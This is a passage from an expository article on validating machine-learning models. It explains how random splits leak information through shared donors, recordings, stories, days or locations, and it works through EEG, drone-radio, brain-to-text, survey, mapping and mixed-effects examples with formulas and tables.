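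With folds split by trial, accuracy on shuffled labels sometimes fell below 50%, to as low as 41% in SEED, which White and Power could not fully explain. The cause is probably the same as in the earlier four-donor example, where a useless model had a pooled AUC of 0. Holding out a clip leaves fewer similar clips with its label in the training data, so the classifier tends to give it the other label.

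White and Power recommend reporting results from random folds, folds by trial and the shuffled control together, and keeping trials short. The control is the most informative when the other two disagree, because its true accuracy is always 50%.

### Experiments with one block per class

An analyst can hold out whole blocks only if each class appears in at least two. In a well-known EEG experiment by Spampinato and colleagues, which did not meet this condition, six people looked at 50 pictures from each of 40 classes and saw all the pictures of a class in one 25-second block. The researchers used 80% of the pictures for training, so each test picture came from a block that had also supplied about 40 training pictures. They reported an accuracy of about 83%, where guessing would give 2.5%.

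Li and colleagues argued that the classifiers had learned to recognise the time of the recording. According to *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a paper on leakage in machine learning, they collected new data, and the high accuracy disappeared when pictures from different classes were shown in random order. The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that slow drift had inflated the 83% accuracy. After filtering out the slow signals they got about 50%, which they attributed to the pictures.

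Palazzo and colleagues' best evidence came from the ten seconds of blank screen between sequences. Drift continues during these blanks, so a classifier that relied on it should have assigned them to the class just before or after. It did so only slightly more often than chance. They also blamed the design of the critics' experiment, which ran for more than 23 minutes with no reported breaks, whereas their own sessions lasted about four minutes each.

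Given the blank-screen test, drift is unlikely to account for the whole 50%, but the source of the rest is still in doubt. When Palazzo and colleagues showed pictures in random order, accuracy on the true classes was at chance. They attribute this to the design, which they say suppresses the brain's response to the pictures. In the original data, each class occupies a single stretch of each person's recording, so holding out that stretch would remove the class from training. No split of one person's data can therefore separate a response to dogs from the state of the recording while the dogs were on the screen. Separating the two would take a new recording in which every class appears in several short blocks.

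Schroeder and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. In one of their three datasets, each participant did all three runs of a difficulty level consecutively on the same day, then returned for two more sessions over the next two weeks. Scores based on the first day alone were on average 10.1 points higher than scores based on all three days, even with schemes that keep blocks whole. On the first day, any drift coincided with changes in difficulty. But the brain signal and the fit of the electrodes also differ between days, which makes prediction across days harder, so leakage doesn't account for all of the 10.1 points.

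### Radio recordings of drones

Engineers who identify drones by their radio signals usually cut a few long recordings into many short segments. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, tested how splitting these segments at random affects scores on DroneRF, a public dataset with four recordings each of two drone models, the AR and the Bebop. A random forest was trained to identify the model from features of the radio spectrum. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) was 0.742 with segments split at random and 0.455, about what guessing would give, with whole recordings held out.

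Two receivers recorded the lower and upper halves of the radio band at the same time and stored them in separate files. Shulman therefore checked whether a model could recognise a flight from one file when the other was in training. Splitting segments at random gave 0.739, grouping them by file gave 0.527, and grouping the two files of each flight together gave 0.524, so nearly all the inflation came from having segments of the same file in both training and test sets.

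The 95% interval for the grouped score, 0.439 to 0.470, looks far too narrow for eight recordings, because Shulman computed it by resampling individual predictions, which treats segments of the same recording as independent. The score can fall slightly below chance because holding out a recording leaves fewer training examples of its class. The dataset can't cleanly test whether a model detects the presence of any drone, because it has only one recording of the background without a drone.

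A simulation showed how the inflation depends on the recordings. Shulman generated two classes that differ on one of 20 features by about 0.77 standard deviations. The best possible rule is a threshold halfway between the classes, which is right 65% of the time. Every recording also got its own random offset on the other 19 features, with no relation to the class. With eight recordings per class, a random forest scored as follows:

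| Size of the offsets relative to the noise | Random split | Recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 49.7% |

Larger offsets widen the gap between the two columns. They make recordings easier to recognise, which raises the score under a random split. They also make the forest rely less on the one useful feature, which lowers its real accuracy. The grouped score of 49.7% is a correct estimate for the forest as trained, though a better rule exists.

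Shulman used a theorem by Thomas Cover to work out when memorising is possible. Take N recordings at random positions in p dimensions, each with a fixed label. The probability that a flat boundary through the origin puts all the recordings of one label on one side is

C(N, p) = 2^(1−N) · Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to p − 1.

This probability is 1 when N is at most p, and 1/2 when N = 2p. With 19 offset features, even a linear classifier can always memorise up to 19 recordings, which is more than the eight in DroneRF, and it can memorise 38 half the time. A random forest can also learn non-linear boundaries, and in the simulation it still scored 97% under a random split with 64 recordings.

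### Texts and days that all donors share

Samples used to decode text from brain recordings are grouped both by person and by text. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, studied models that try to reproduce a passage from a recording of someone listening to or reading it. Their main dataset has brain scans from 345 people who listened to 27 stories, with many people hearing the same one. Holding out people leaves the test stories in the training data through other listeners, so the text generator can memorise them.

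The table gives BLEU-1 scores for UniCoRN, a published model, on the ordinary test set, on an extra test set that shares no people or text with the training data, and with shuffled brain signals as input. BLEU-1 measures how many of the generated words match the real text (higher is better).

| Split | Ordinary test set | Extra test set | Shuffled brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.2 | 17.0 | 48.5 |
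| By person | 49.6 | 18.4 | 47.4 |
| By story | 26.4 | 23.3 | 20.2 |
| By person and story | 22.8 | 21.6 | 18.2 |

Holding out only people barely changed the inflated score. The model did almost as well with shuffled signals, so nearly all its apparent performance came from text that was also in the training data. Holding out both people and stories removed the inflation and gave a score close to the one on the extra test set. Under that split, the brain signals contributed 4.6 points.

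Yin and colleagues had to discard some samples to split both ways, as two-way holdout always requires. The model still did better on the extra test set, scoring 21.6 against 17.0 after a random split. Their validation data, used to monitor training, leaked in the same way as the test data. For the part of the model that processes brain scans, the validation error kept falling long after it should have begun to rise. Leakage in the validation data can therefore produce a worse model as well as an inflated score.

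Yin and colleagues call every earlier way of splitting these data wrong. They are right about decoders meant for new people reading new text. But a split by story suits a decoder that is calibrated while a person listens to some stories and then used on the same person with new ones.

Days can leak between donors in the same way as stories do. Weather data give an example, with stations in place of donors. *RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used 618,650 daily records from 35 stations in Bangladesh to predict whether it would rain the next day. A random forest given only the station and the date had an AUC of 0.889 under a random split but 0.835 on future years, below the 0.859 of a simple table of how often it rains at each station at that time of year.

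The forest had inferred the day's weather from other stations' records. Under a random split, about 80% of those records for the target day are in training, and rain at one station is correlated with rain at others. To confirm this, Alve and colleagues gave another model the average rainfall at all other stations on the target day, and its AUC on future years rose from 0.849 to 0.921. Holding out whole stations would not prevent this leakage, because the training set would still include the remaining stations' records from the same days.

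### Leakage and change over time

A model usually scores lower on later days than under a random split, partly because of leakage and partly because the data change over time. A hospital buys a new scanner, or its mix of patients shifts, and patterns from last year fit this year's samples less well. Leakage inflates the estimate without affecting later performance, while change over time lowers the performance itself, whatever split the analyst chose. Better folds fix leakage, but they can only reveal a drop caused by change over time, and the model may need retraining on recent data.

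An analyst can separate the two by comparing three scores from training sets of equal size:

1. Test on samples drawn at random.
2. Test on whole days drawn at random from the full period.
3. Test on the latest days only.

The drop from the first score to the second comes from shared days, and the drop from the second to the third comes mainly from change over time. These two effects are harder to separate if neighbouring days resemble each other, because a randomly held-out day then still has similar days in the training set.

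*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) uses a similar design on software, with a model that predicts how soon programmers will remove a line of code. Lines that a programmer adds in one commit, a saved batch of changes, correspond to samples from one session. The concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model puts in the right order, was 0.83 when lines were split by file, about 0.75 when split by commit, and 0.72 when the model predicted forward in time. Shared commits thus explain about 0.08 of the 0.11 gap. The remaining 0.03 may reflect change over time, or links between commits that splitting by commit left in place.

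Training size matters for a fair comparison because forward-in-time folds begin with little data. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, handled this with a control that used the same fold sizes but shuffled the rows. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, shuffling raised the AUC by 0.023 on average, but it raised the AUC in only 57% of the datasets. The largest increase, 0.12 for credit card fraud, came from a subsample of 20,000 rows and shrank to 0.013 on the full 284,000. On 92 sets of currency prices, which Roth expected to contain no usable pattern over time, the average change was −0.006. Roth attributes the increases to real drift in the data, such as changing methods of fraud, but still classes them as a form of leakage. Whether or not they are called leakage, the shuffled score is too high for someone who must forecast, and removing shared days would not restore the lost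 accuracy.

The gap also depends on which later day the analyst tests. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports random-split and next-day scores for three models that predict clicks on advertisements. For all three, AUC was about 0.014 higher on the random split from one starting date, but the differences were within 0.001 of zero from another. From the first date, none of the models did best on the nearest day, so performance did not simply decline with distance in time. Some days are harder to predict than others, and a single test day is not enough to tell a hard day from a lasting change.

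The rainfall data show the same effect over decades. The later years were easier to predict, with the simple seasonal table scoring 0.847 on random days and 0.859 on the later years. Forests that also received recent rainfall scored 0.883 under a random split and 0.879 on future years, so their lead over the table shrank from 0.036 to 0.020. The forest scores alone would suggest little leakage and little change, so scores from different periods should be compared with a simple baseline on the same days.

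Testing on later samples does not remove leakage through other shared groups. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) describes models that separate the colours of objects in a film frame from the lighting. Their accuracy was 17.65 decibels when frames were split at random, 17.28 when the models trained on the earlier part of each scene and were tested on the rest, and 16.16 when whole scenes were held out. The same characters, materials and lights persist through a scene, so the later frames still resembled the training frames. Decibels are logarithmic, so the 1.12-decibel drop between the last two figures means that squared error was about 29% higher on new scenes than on later frames of the training scenes.

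## When a random split is adequate and when a grouped split is too strict

A random split is misleading when a model will be used on donors or days missing from its training data. It is adequate when new samples will resemble the training samples as closely as the held-out ones do, or when the groups hardly differ. A grouped split can underestimate how well a model will perform in use.

### Same people, same conditions

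As Saeb and colleagues note, random and grouped splits are identical when each donor contributes one sample. A random split is also right when the model is meant to fill gaps in blocks that a laboratory has already partly measured.

Holding out the owner of a personal device tests a situation that never arises, and Baygin and colleagues accept that a personalised EEG model may train on earlier parts of a person's recording if it will predict later parts. A random split suits such a model only if conditions stay the same between calibration and use, as when someone calibrates and uses a device in one stable session. A device worn for weeks needs a split by day. In the grid of donors and days, the expected error for a known donor is 1 on a known day and 2.33 on a new one, and a random split estimates only the first. A random split also lets the model use a patient's later condition to predict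 an earlier one.

Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026), in *Take it Personally*, tested whether a smartwatch can detect intense emotion from the pulse, using 3,066 labelled ten-second recordings from 24 people. They split the data by day because a random split could have put recordings from the same minute on both sides. For each person, the first 30% of days went to training, the next 20% to validation and the last 50% to testing. On the same test days, they compared models trained on other people, on the wearer's own earlier days, or on both. The wearer's own data helped more than pretraining on unlabelled recordings from other people. When whole people were held out, the pretrained models did not beat naive baselines. A split by donor alone would not have shown the value of personal calibration.

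### How different the groups must be

The earlier calculation for the four donors can be rewritten in terms of the ICC. For a model that predicts from the averages of m groups, an outcome with a total variance of 1 and an ICC of ρ gives an error of 1 − ρ under a random split and 1 + ρ/m on a new group. The inflation is the difference:

ρ(1 + 1/m)

With 50 groups and an ICC of 0.01, this is about 1% of the variance, which few analysts would notice. With the grid's four donors and an ICC of 0.67, it is 83%.

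Karim and Hossain (2026), in *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, turned this dependence into a check that an analyst can run before validating any model. They work with health surveys, which first sample areas or similar units and then people within them, so the groups are clusters of people. The check uses two ICCs, and runs as follows:

1. Give every group a unique code. One of their surveys reused 111 codes for 655 different groups, and grouping on the raw codes would have merged them.
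2. Compute the ICC of the outcome.
3. Fit a LASSO, a linear model that sets some coefficients to zero, to the full data set, with the penalty that gives the lowest cross-validated error.
4. Take each sample's linear predictor, the weighted sum of features that the model converts into a probability.
5. Compute the ICC of the linear predictor. At about 0.1 or more, insist on grouped folds.

Both ICCs come from a one-way analysis of variance. If B is the mean square between groups, W the mean square within groups, and m now stands for the number of samples per group, the usual formula is

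ICC = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

With 50 samples per group, B = 6 and W = 1, the ICC is 5/55, or 0.09, just under the trigger.

Karim and Hossain calibrated the trigger on simulated populations of 400 groups with 60 people each. The outcome was yes or no and depended on eight features, and one setting controlled how much both the features and the outcome varied between groups. They drew 60 whole groups, fitted a logistic regression, and compared the AUC from random and grouped five-fold cross-validation with the true AUC on the groups they had not drawn. They did this 200 times at each setting. Grouped folds stayed approximately correct throughout, while random folds became more optimistic as the ICC rose:

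| ICC of the linear predictor | Random-fold AUC minus true AUC on new groups |
|---|---|
| about 0.10 | −0.001 |
| 0.21 | +0.003 |
| 0.39 | +0.011 |
| 0.62 | +0.024 |

Karim and Hossain then varied the learner, the survey weights, the group sizes and other features of the design. Wherever the outcome differed between groups, optimism rose with the ICC of the linear predictor, and it passed 0.01 at an ICC between roughly 0.2 and 0.4. Random forests were the most affected. Because the check uses a linear model, it may miss combinations of features that a forest could use to recognise a group. They therefore advise comparing random and grouped splits directly for such a learner if the outcome's ICC is much larger than that of the linear predictor.

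Two further simulations separated the causes of inflation. When only the outcome varied between groups, the features carried no information about the group, and random folds did not give optimistic estimates. When only the features varied between groups, the model could distinguish the groups, but this did not improve its predictions, and the optimism was negligible. Inflation therefore requires both the outcome and the features to vary between groups. The second simulation still gave a high ICC for the linear predictor, so this check can give a false alarm, but that leads only to some unnecessary care.

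### Three surveys with low ICCs

Karim and Hossain next ran both kinds of fold on three American health surveys, with a LASSO and a random forest. They predicted disabling chronic pain in the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), diabetes in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), and thoughts of suicide among high-school students in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey (YRBS). For YRBS, they decided in advance that a noticeable difference was plausible only if the ICC of the linear predictor reached about 0.10.

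| | NHIS 2016 | NHANES 2017–18 | YRBS 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32,980 | 4,152 | 9,838 |
| Groups | 655 | 30 | 73 |
| ICC of the outcome | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| ICC of the linear predictor | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| Design effect | 1.69 | 1.56 | 18.4 |
| Random minus grouped AUC, LASSO | 0.0000 | −0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Random minus grouped AUC, random forest | −0.0002 | −0.0038 | −0.0002 |

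No difference exceeded 0.004, and every 95% interval lay within 0.01 of zero. Only the interval for the NHANES forest excluded zero, and in that case the random folds gave the lower score, whereas leakage would have raised it. All three surveys had low ICCs, so they show that the check avoids false warnings, but only the simulations provide evidence that it gives a warning when one is needed.

Mistakes with survey weights affected the results far more than the choice of folds did. An early version of the analysis treated raw weights, which averaged about 3,200, as counts of people. The calibration slope, which should be near 1, came out near 10¹⁴. A similar error made one confidence interval about eight times too narrow, so trivial differences between the splits looked meaningful.

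The design effect, the usual measure of how much a survey's structure matters, is the variance of the survey's estimate of a mean divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For equal groups of m people and equal weights it is about 1 + (m − 1)·ICC, so it grows with group size even if people in a group barely resemble each other. An ICC of 0.012 gives a design effect of 2.6 with 135 people per group, roughly the YRBS average, and 13 with 1,000, but the inflation calculated above stays near 1.2% of the variance in both cases. Unequal weights raise the design effect further without making any group easier to recognise. YRBS had a design effect of 18.4 and no measurable inflation.

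Karim and Hossain still recommend grouped folds by default, since they have almost no downside. They expect grouping to matter for households (ICCs up to about 0.3), academic results within schools (0.1 to 0.25), and villages in poorer countries (0.03 to 0.71).

The survey results are weak evidence about cells or recordings. In a survey each person supplies one row, so a random split never puts the same person on both sides. It can separate neighbours, but their health is mostly unrelated. Two thousand cells from one donor, however, share a genome, a medical history and often a culture dish. If the outcome is a diagnosis, all of a donor's samples have the same label, so W is zero and the formula gives an outcome ICC of exactly 1. The trigger of 0.1 comes from simulations with 60 groups and eight features, and Karim and Hossain describe it as a screening threshold with no formal derivation.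 A model with thousands of genes and four donors can tell its groups apart far more easily than a model could in those simulations.

### Little's objections and the reply

In the exchange published by Little and colleagues, Max Little argued that subject-wise folds can do harm even when donors differ strongly. His mixture argument, that these folds train and test on different distributions, is correct for donors already seen, as explained earlier. He also cited a remote monitoring study of Parkinson's patients, in which successive voice recordings from one person had an average correlation of only 0.06. He concluded that the samples were effectively independent, which would remove the main reason for grouping.

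The correlation he measured cannot settle that. Serial correlation within a person measures whether a value above that person's average tends to follow another above-average value. It doesn't measure the average itself, which is what a random split leaks. In the grid, two cells from the same donor have unrelated noise, so their serial correlation is zero. Yet the ICC is 0.67, and a random split understates the error on a new donor by a factor of six.

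A grouped split does create a mismatch between training and test distributions, but the next patient will differ from the training set in the same way. For diagnosis, the training and test participants must match in distribution, rather than their samples. Saeb and colleagues argued in their reply that if a study recruits at random from the target population, an unseen participant represents that population as well as any other member. They remarked that a random split of a small study would let a model diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length.

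In their reply, Saeb and colleagues also conceded that a subject-wise score can be too high. A developer who tries many versions of a model on the same small group also adapts it to the held-out people, even if the algorithm never trains on them. They recommended isolating a test set from the start or running a preregistered replication.

Little also objected that leave-one-subject-out estimates vary widely because people differ and studies are small. Gaël Varoquaux agreed that tiny test sets are unreliable and advised holding out 10% to 20% of the data many times. With few donors, this advice conflicts with the need for large training sets.

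New folds cannot remove a confounder, but the test set can be chosen to control for one, as in a study of brain age that Varoquaux described. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement alters the images, so a model could estimate age from movement. The researchers tested their model on people chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. Varoquaux warned against choosing the training set the same way, because that would leave less training data and a model whose predictions movement could easily distort.

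Little suggested running both kinds of split and treating an unexpected gap between their results as a sign of confounding by identity. A gap can also arise because grouping reduces the variety of the training data, so it needs a follow-up test. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* reports that classifiers trained under a random split to identify the child instead of the diagnosis were right every time.

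In *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a tutorial for health care, Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) suggest that a random split might serve for diagnosis at a single clinical encounter and a subject-wise split for prognosis over time. But if the split should match how the model will be used, diagnosis at a first visit calls for a subject-wise split, because the patient is new to the model.

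### Pessimism from smaller training sets

Grouped folds do underestimate performance on new donors, because each model trains on fewer donors than the final one. For a model that predicts from group averages, with between-donor variance σ², m donors and K equal folds, the expected squared error is too high by σ²/(m(K − 1)). A random split makes it too low by σ²(1 + 1/m). Dividing the first by the second gives

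pessimism of grouped folds / optimism of random folds = 1 / ((K − 1)(m + 1))

With four donors and two folds, the error in the grouped estimate is one fifth of the error in the random-split estimate. With 20 donors and five folds, it is about one hundredth.

Models that learn a complicated relation between features and outcome lose more accuracy when they are trained on fewer donors. In the smartphone activity data of Saeb and colleagues, described earlier, the error of about 7% with 30 subject-wise folds is probably close to the truth. If so, the two-fold estimate of 9% is two points too pessimistic and the random split's 2% is five points too optimistic. Their simulation cannot show this pessimism, because they measured the "true" error on new people using classifiers trained on only half of the simulated subjects, the same number as for the estimate.

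Little's underfitting argument, that holding out a person may remove a pattern the model needs, is a stronger version of the same point. Suppose three of ten donors are each the only one of their type. In leave-one-donor-out validation, the model fails on those three. But if the donors are a random sample of the population, a held-out donor's type is as likely to be missing from the other nine as a new donor's type is to be missing from any nine donors. The score, including those failures, is therefore a fair estimate for a model trained on nine donors, and the final model, trained on ten, will do only slightly better.

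Researchers nevertheless use the argument to discount grouped scores. In *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, Chopra, Moroni and colleagues (2021) irradiated 24 minipigs and predicted which would survive from gene activity in blood taken one, three and seven days later. Accuracy was as high or higher with random splits than with subject-wise ones. The researchers attributed the gap to overfitting with random splits and underfitting with subject-wise splits, and called the subject-wise figure "downwardly biased".

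The bias from training on fewer animals must have been small. The study's 276 test sets of six samples match the number of ways to hold out two animals with three samples each, which leaves 22 of the 24 for training. In the group-average model, leaving out two animals raises the estimated error by less than half a per cent of the variance between animals, while a random split lowers it by slightly more than that whole variance. Choosing the number of genes also pushed the score up. Subject-wise accuracy peaked at nine genes, at about 95% for the better classifier, and the researchers carried that result forward.

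Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, ran the shuffling test described earlier on more data sets and larger groups of people. With random splits, the shuffled scores stayed above 0.5 in all eight data sets, including voice recordings from 240 people and tapping recordings from 290. Underfitting alone therefore cannot explain the gap in large studies either.

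Grouping by something other than donors can underestimate accuracy by more. When White and Power grouped folds by trial, the estimates were as much as 11 points below the known accuracy.

### The same dispute over maps

Ecologists have argued over the same question for locations rather than donors. They measure forest biomass at scattered plots, train a model on satellite and climate data, and predict biomass everywhere else. Nearby plots resemble each other, so a random split puts plots much like the test plots in the training set.

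Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, combined inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. A random forest reached an R² of 0.53 under random ten-fold cross-validation and 0.14 when they held out whole regions. They also removed all training squares within a set distance of each test square. R² fell from 0.50 without this buffer to about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and almost zero beyond 100.

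The random forest had learned to identify locations. It could predict a square's coordinates to within about 25 kilometres from the same satellite and climate features, and a model that used only the coordinates predicted biomass just as well. Identifying the location had the same effect here as identifying the donor has in a medical study.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that a map's accuracy is its average error over every square, including squares close to training plots. The sound way to estimate it is to test the map on a probability sample, in which every square has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The estimate is then unbiased even if some test squares lie next to training plots.

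They tested their view on a biomass map of part of the Amazon, treating the map as the truth. They drew 500 squares as sample plots, trained a random forest on them, and compared each cross-validation estimate of its error with the true error over the full map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of sampling. Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates when the plots lay evenly or at random across the map, but underestimated the error when the plots were clustered. Both kinds of spatial fold overestimated the error, even for clustered plots.

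Ploton and colleagues measured how well a model predicts far from any plot, whereas Wadoux and colleagues measured how well it predicts on average over a particular map. A map with randomly scattered plots fits Little's mixture, since new squares come from the same regions as the training squares. With clustered plots, much of the map is like a new donor, and Wadoux and colleagues agree that random folds then fail. Their claim that spatial folds are never suitable goes further than their experiment supports, because they did not test a map of an entirely new region.

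Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated the Amazon simulation and added that case, along with moderately clustered plots. They favour a method that measures how far each square on the map lies from its nearest plot, then builds folds in which the held-out plots lie at similar distances from the training plots. These folds gave reliable estimates in every case except the new region, where both they and the spatial folds were too optimistic. They advise quoting a score only for the parts of a map whose features resemble those in the training and validation data.

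Test points can differ from the map in environment as well as distance. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, weight the held-out errors so that the weighted test points match the map in both. In their simulations, matching distance alone removed the bias for clustered plots but not for plots that favoured one kind of environment. Weighting on both nearly removed it in all three sampling designs, provided that the test points covered the full range of conditions on the map.

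They then mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities, so the stations over-represent difficult places. The weighted error estimate was typically 15% to 35% lower than the estimates from other methods, including random folds. Nobody knows the true error over the whole country, and the weighted estimate rested on the equivalent of only 63 observations. But a lower error is plausible, and it shows that even a random split can be too pessimistic.

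Cross-validation grouped by donor can also overestimate the error when the study's mix of donors differs from that of the intended clinic. Suppose a model's squared error is 9 on hospital patients and 4 on other people, and a study recruits equal numbers of each. Folds grouped by donor give an estimate of 6.5. If only a tenth of the people in the clinic resemble the hospital patients, the error there will be 4.5. The analyst can correct the estimate by weighting the donors to match the clinic's mix.

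*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports a random and a spatial score together as bounds on the true performance. The two scores are more informative than either alone, but the true performance can fall outside them. In the German data, random and spatial folds both gave errors above the weighted estimate, and in the simulated new region both were too optimistic.

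If an analyst knows how often each kind of case will occur, a weighted average is more useful than a range. In the grid, the expected error on a new day is 2.33 for a known donor and 7.67 for a new one. If 70% of a clinic's predictions are for known donors, its expected error is 0.7 × 2.33 + 0.3 × 7.67, or about 3.9.

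## Tuning for donors already seen or for new ones

A clinic's mix of known and new donors affects the error it should expect and can also change which model it should use. Analysts use cross-validation scores to choose features, penalties and the length of training, and the setting that scores best on random folds can perform worse than others on donors absent from the training data.

### How the folds choose the setting

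Take donor effects with variance 4 and noise with variance 1, as in the grid, but leave out the days and suppose that the analyst knows the overall mean μ. For a donor with n measured cells, the average of those cells differs from μ by the donor's effect plus noise of variance 1/n. A model can add a fraction w of that difference to μ when it predicts the donor's next cell. The expected squared error is then

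4(1 − w)² + w²/n + 1

and it is smallest when

w = n·4 / (n·4 + 1).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each donor's estimate towards the overall mean. The weight is 0 for an unseen donor, for whom the model can only predict μ, 0.8 after one measurement and 0.89 after two. The error falls from 5 for an unseen donor to 1.8 after one measurement and 1.44 after two, so measuring a single cell removes most of the extra error for a new donor.

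Ridge regression gives the same weight if the model has one indicator column per donor and a penalty λ on the squared coefficients. Each donor's coefficient is then the observed difference times n/(n + λ), and the best λ is the noise variance divided by the donor variance, here 1/4. Tuning λ on random folds should give a value near 1/4. Folds by donor give no information about λ, because a held-out donor has no fitted coefficient and so the error is 5 whatever the penalty.

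The choice is harder when the model has no donor codes but identifies donors from their gene activity, because it then cannot detect that a donor is new. Suppose it matches every test cell to the most similar training donor and adds a fraction w of that donor's effect, which is estimated almost exactly from thousands of cells. For a known donor, the match is right and the error is 4(1 − w)² + 1. For a new donor, the match is an unrelated person and the error is 4 + 4w² + 1. Tuning on random folds gives w = 1, with an error of 1 on known donors and 9 on new ones. Tuning on folds grouped by donor gives w = 0, with an error of 5 on both. If a share q of future samples comes from new donors, the average error is smallest at w = 1 − q. When q is one half, this gives an error of 2 on known donors and 6 on new ones, an average of 4, compared with an average of 5 for either w = 0 or w = 1.

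Weak regularisation and long training act much like a large w, since both let a model fit more of each training donor's peculiarities. An analyst who tunes them on random folds will tend to choose too small a penalty and too many training steps to predict well for new donors.

### The break-even share of new donors

Suppose model A has an accuracy of 0.90 on seen donors and 0.70 on unseen ones, while model B has 0.84 and 0.78. Random folds favour A and folds by donor favour B. If a share q of future samples comes from unseen donors, the expected accuracies are

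A: 0.90(1 − q) + 0.70q = 0.90 − 0.20q

B: 0.84(1 − q) + 0.78q = 0.84 − 0.06q

A and B score the same when 0.14q = 0.06, so B is better once q, the share of unseen donors, exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. In general, if A leads by a on seen donors and B leads by b on unseen ones, they score the same when the share of unseen donors is a/(a + b). A clinic with 30% new patients would get 0.84 from A and 0.82 from B. With 60% new patients, it would get 0.78 from A and 0.80 from B.

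The break-even point is sensitive to errors in the scores. If B's real lead on unseen donors were 0.03 instead of 0.08, the point would move to 67%, and if it were 0.13, to 32%. Analysts should therefore report both scores for every candidate, so that readers whose clinics have a different mix of known and new donors can redo the calculation. The weighted average is exact for accuracy and squared error, which are averages over samples, but it is only a rough guide for the AUC, which also depends on pairs of one known and one new donor.

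A clinic that keeps records of its patients can use A for known donors and B for new ones instead of choosing one model. At the break-even mix, this gives an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for either model alone. The conflict between the two kinds of donor is therefore greatest when one model must serve both and they can't be told apart.

### Models with a separate part for each group

A mixed-effects model has that switch built in. It has a part shared by all groups and a group-specific part, which it shrinks as above and sets to zero for a new group. Its predictions therefore depend on whether the group is known, and so does the right score for comparing versions of the model.

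The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a model by its fit to the training data minus a penalty for flexibility, has long had two versions, conditional and marginal. *Model Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (2013) reports a proof by Fang that, with many groups, leaving out one observation at a time is equivalent to the conditional AIC, and leaving out one group at a time is equivalent to the marginal AIC. *Conditional Model Selection in Mixed-Effects Models with cAIC4* (2018) calls the marginal view more plausible when new observations come from new groups. The same distinction applies to a Bayesian relative of the AIC, according to *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (2018). An analyst who accepts a program's default criterion is therefore also choosing, perhaps without noticing, whether to tune for groups already seen or for new ones.

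Modelling the groups can improve predictions even for a new group. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, split the prediction error in a new hospital into the error in estimating the shared coefficients, the variance between hospitals, and noise. A linear mixed model and an ordinary regression differ only in the first component. The mixed model estimates the shared coefficients more precisely because it accounts for the similarity between patients in the same hospital.

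Their simulations used the variances of the example above, 4 between groups and 1 for noise, so no model could have an error below 5 on new groups. With 50 samples from ten groups, the error was 6.72 for ordinary regression and 5.82 for the mixed model. With 1,000 samples from 50 groups, the errors were 5.09 and 5.05. When the 1,000 samples came from ten groups, the mixed model's error was 5.45. The earlier formula for a new donor on a seen day, 4(1 + 1/m) + 1, gives 5.08 for 50 groups and 5.4 for ten.

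Zhang and colleagues then predicted length of stay in intensive care, training on 813 stays in ten American hospitals. On other stays in the same hospitals, the mixed model's squared error was 10% lower than that of ordinary regression (0.201 against 0.223). On 20 hospitals not in the training data, it was 5% lower (0.532 against 0.560). The researchers tested on the 20 hospitals with the most unusual stays and trained on the next ten, a setting in which they expected the mixed model to do well, so the 5% gain is not typical.

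With a yes-or-no outcome, predictions for new groups should also be less confident. In *Neural Generalized Mixed-Effects Models*, Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei (2026) replaced the linear parts of a mixed model with neural networks. They proved that the best guess at the class for a new group depends only on the part of the model shared across groups. But the best probability also depends on how much groups vary. If the shared part gives a probability of 0.88 (a log-odds of 2) and group effects have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the average probability across new groups is only about 0.77.

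One of their tests was to tell treated cells from untreated ones in microscope images grouped by imaging site. Networks that received the site's identity as an input had the highest accuracy on known sites, but they had a worse log-loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes, than the mixed-effects network. On new sites the mixed-effects network was better on both measures. An analyst who looked only at accuracy on known sites would have picked a network that was overconfident there and less accurate on new ones.

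Nguyen, Treacher and Montillo (2023) report the clearest reversal in *Adversarially-Regularized Mixed Effects Deep Learning (ARMED) Models Improve Interpretability, Performance, and Generalization*. They trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from 12 study sites, then tested them on other scans from those sites and on scans from 51 more sites. Some of the networks used an adversary, a second network trained to predict the site from the main network's internal features. Training penalises the main network when the adversary succeeds, so the main network learns to drop information about the site. ARMED combines the adversary with a group-specific part. The table gives the AUC.

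| Network | Seen sites | Unseen sites |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.703 | 0.603 |
| Site identity as an input to every convolutional layer | 0.901 | 0.538 |
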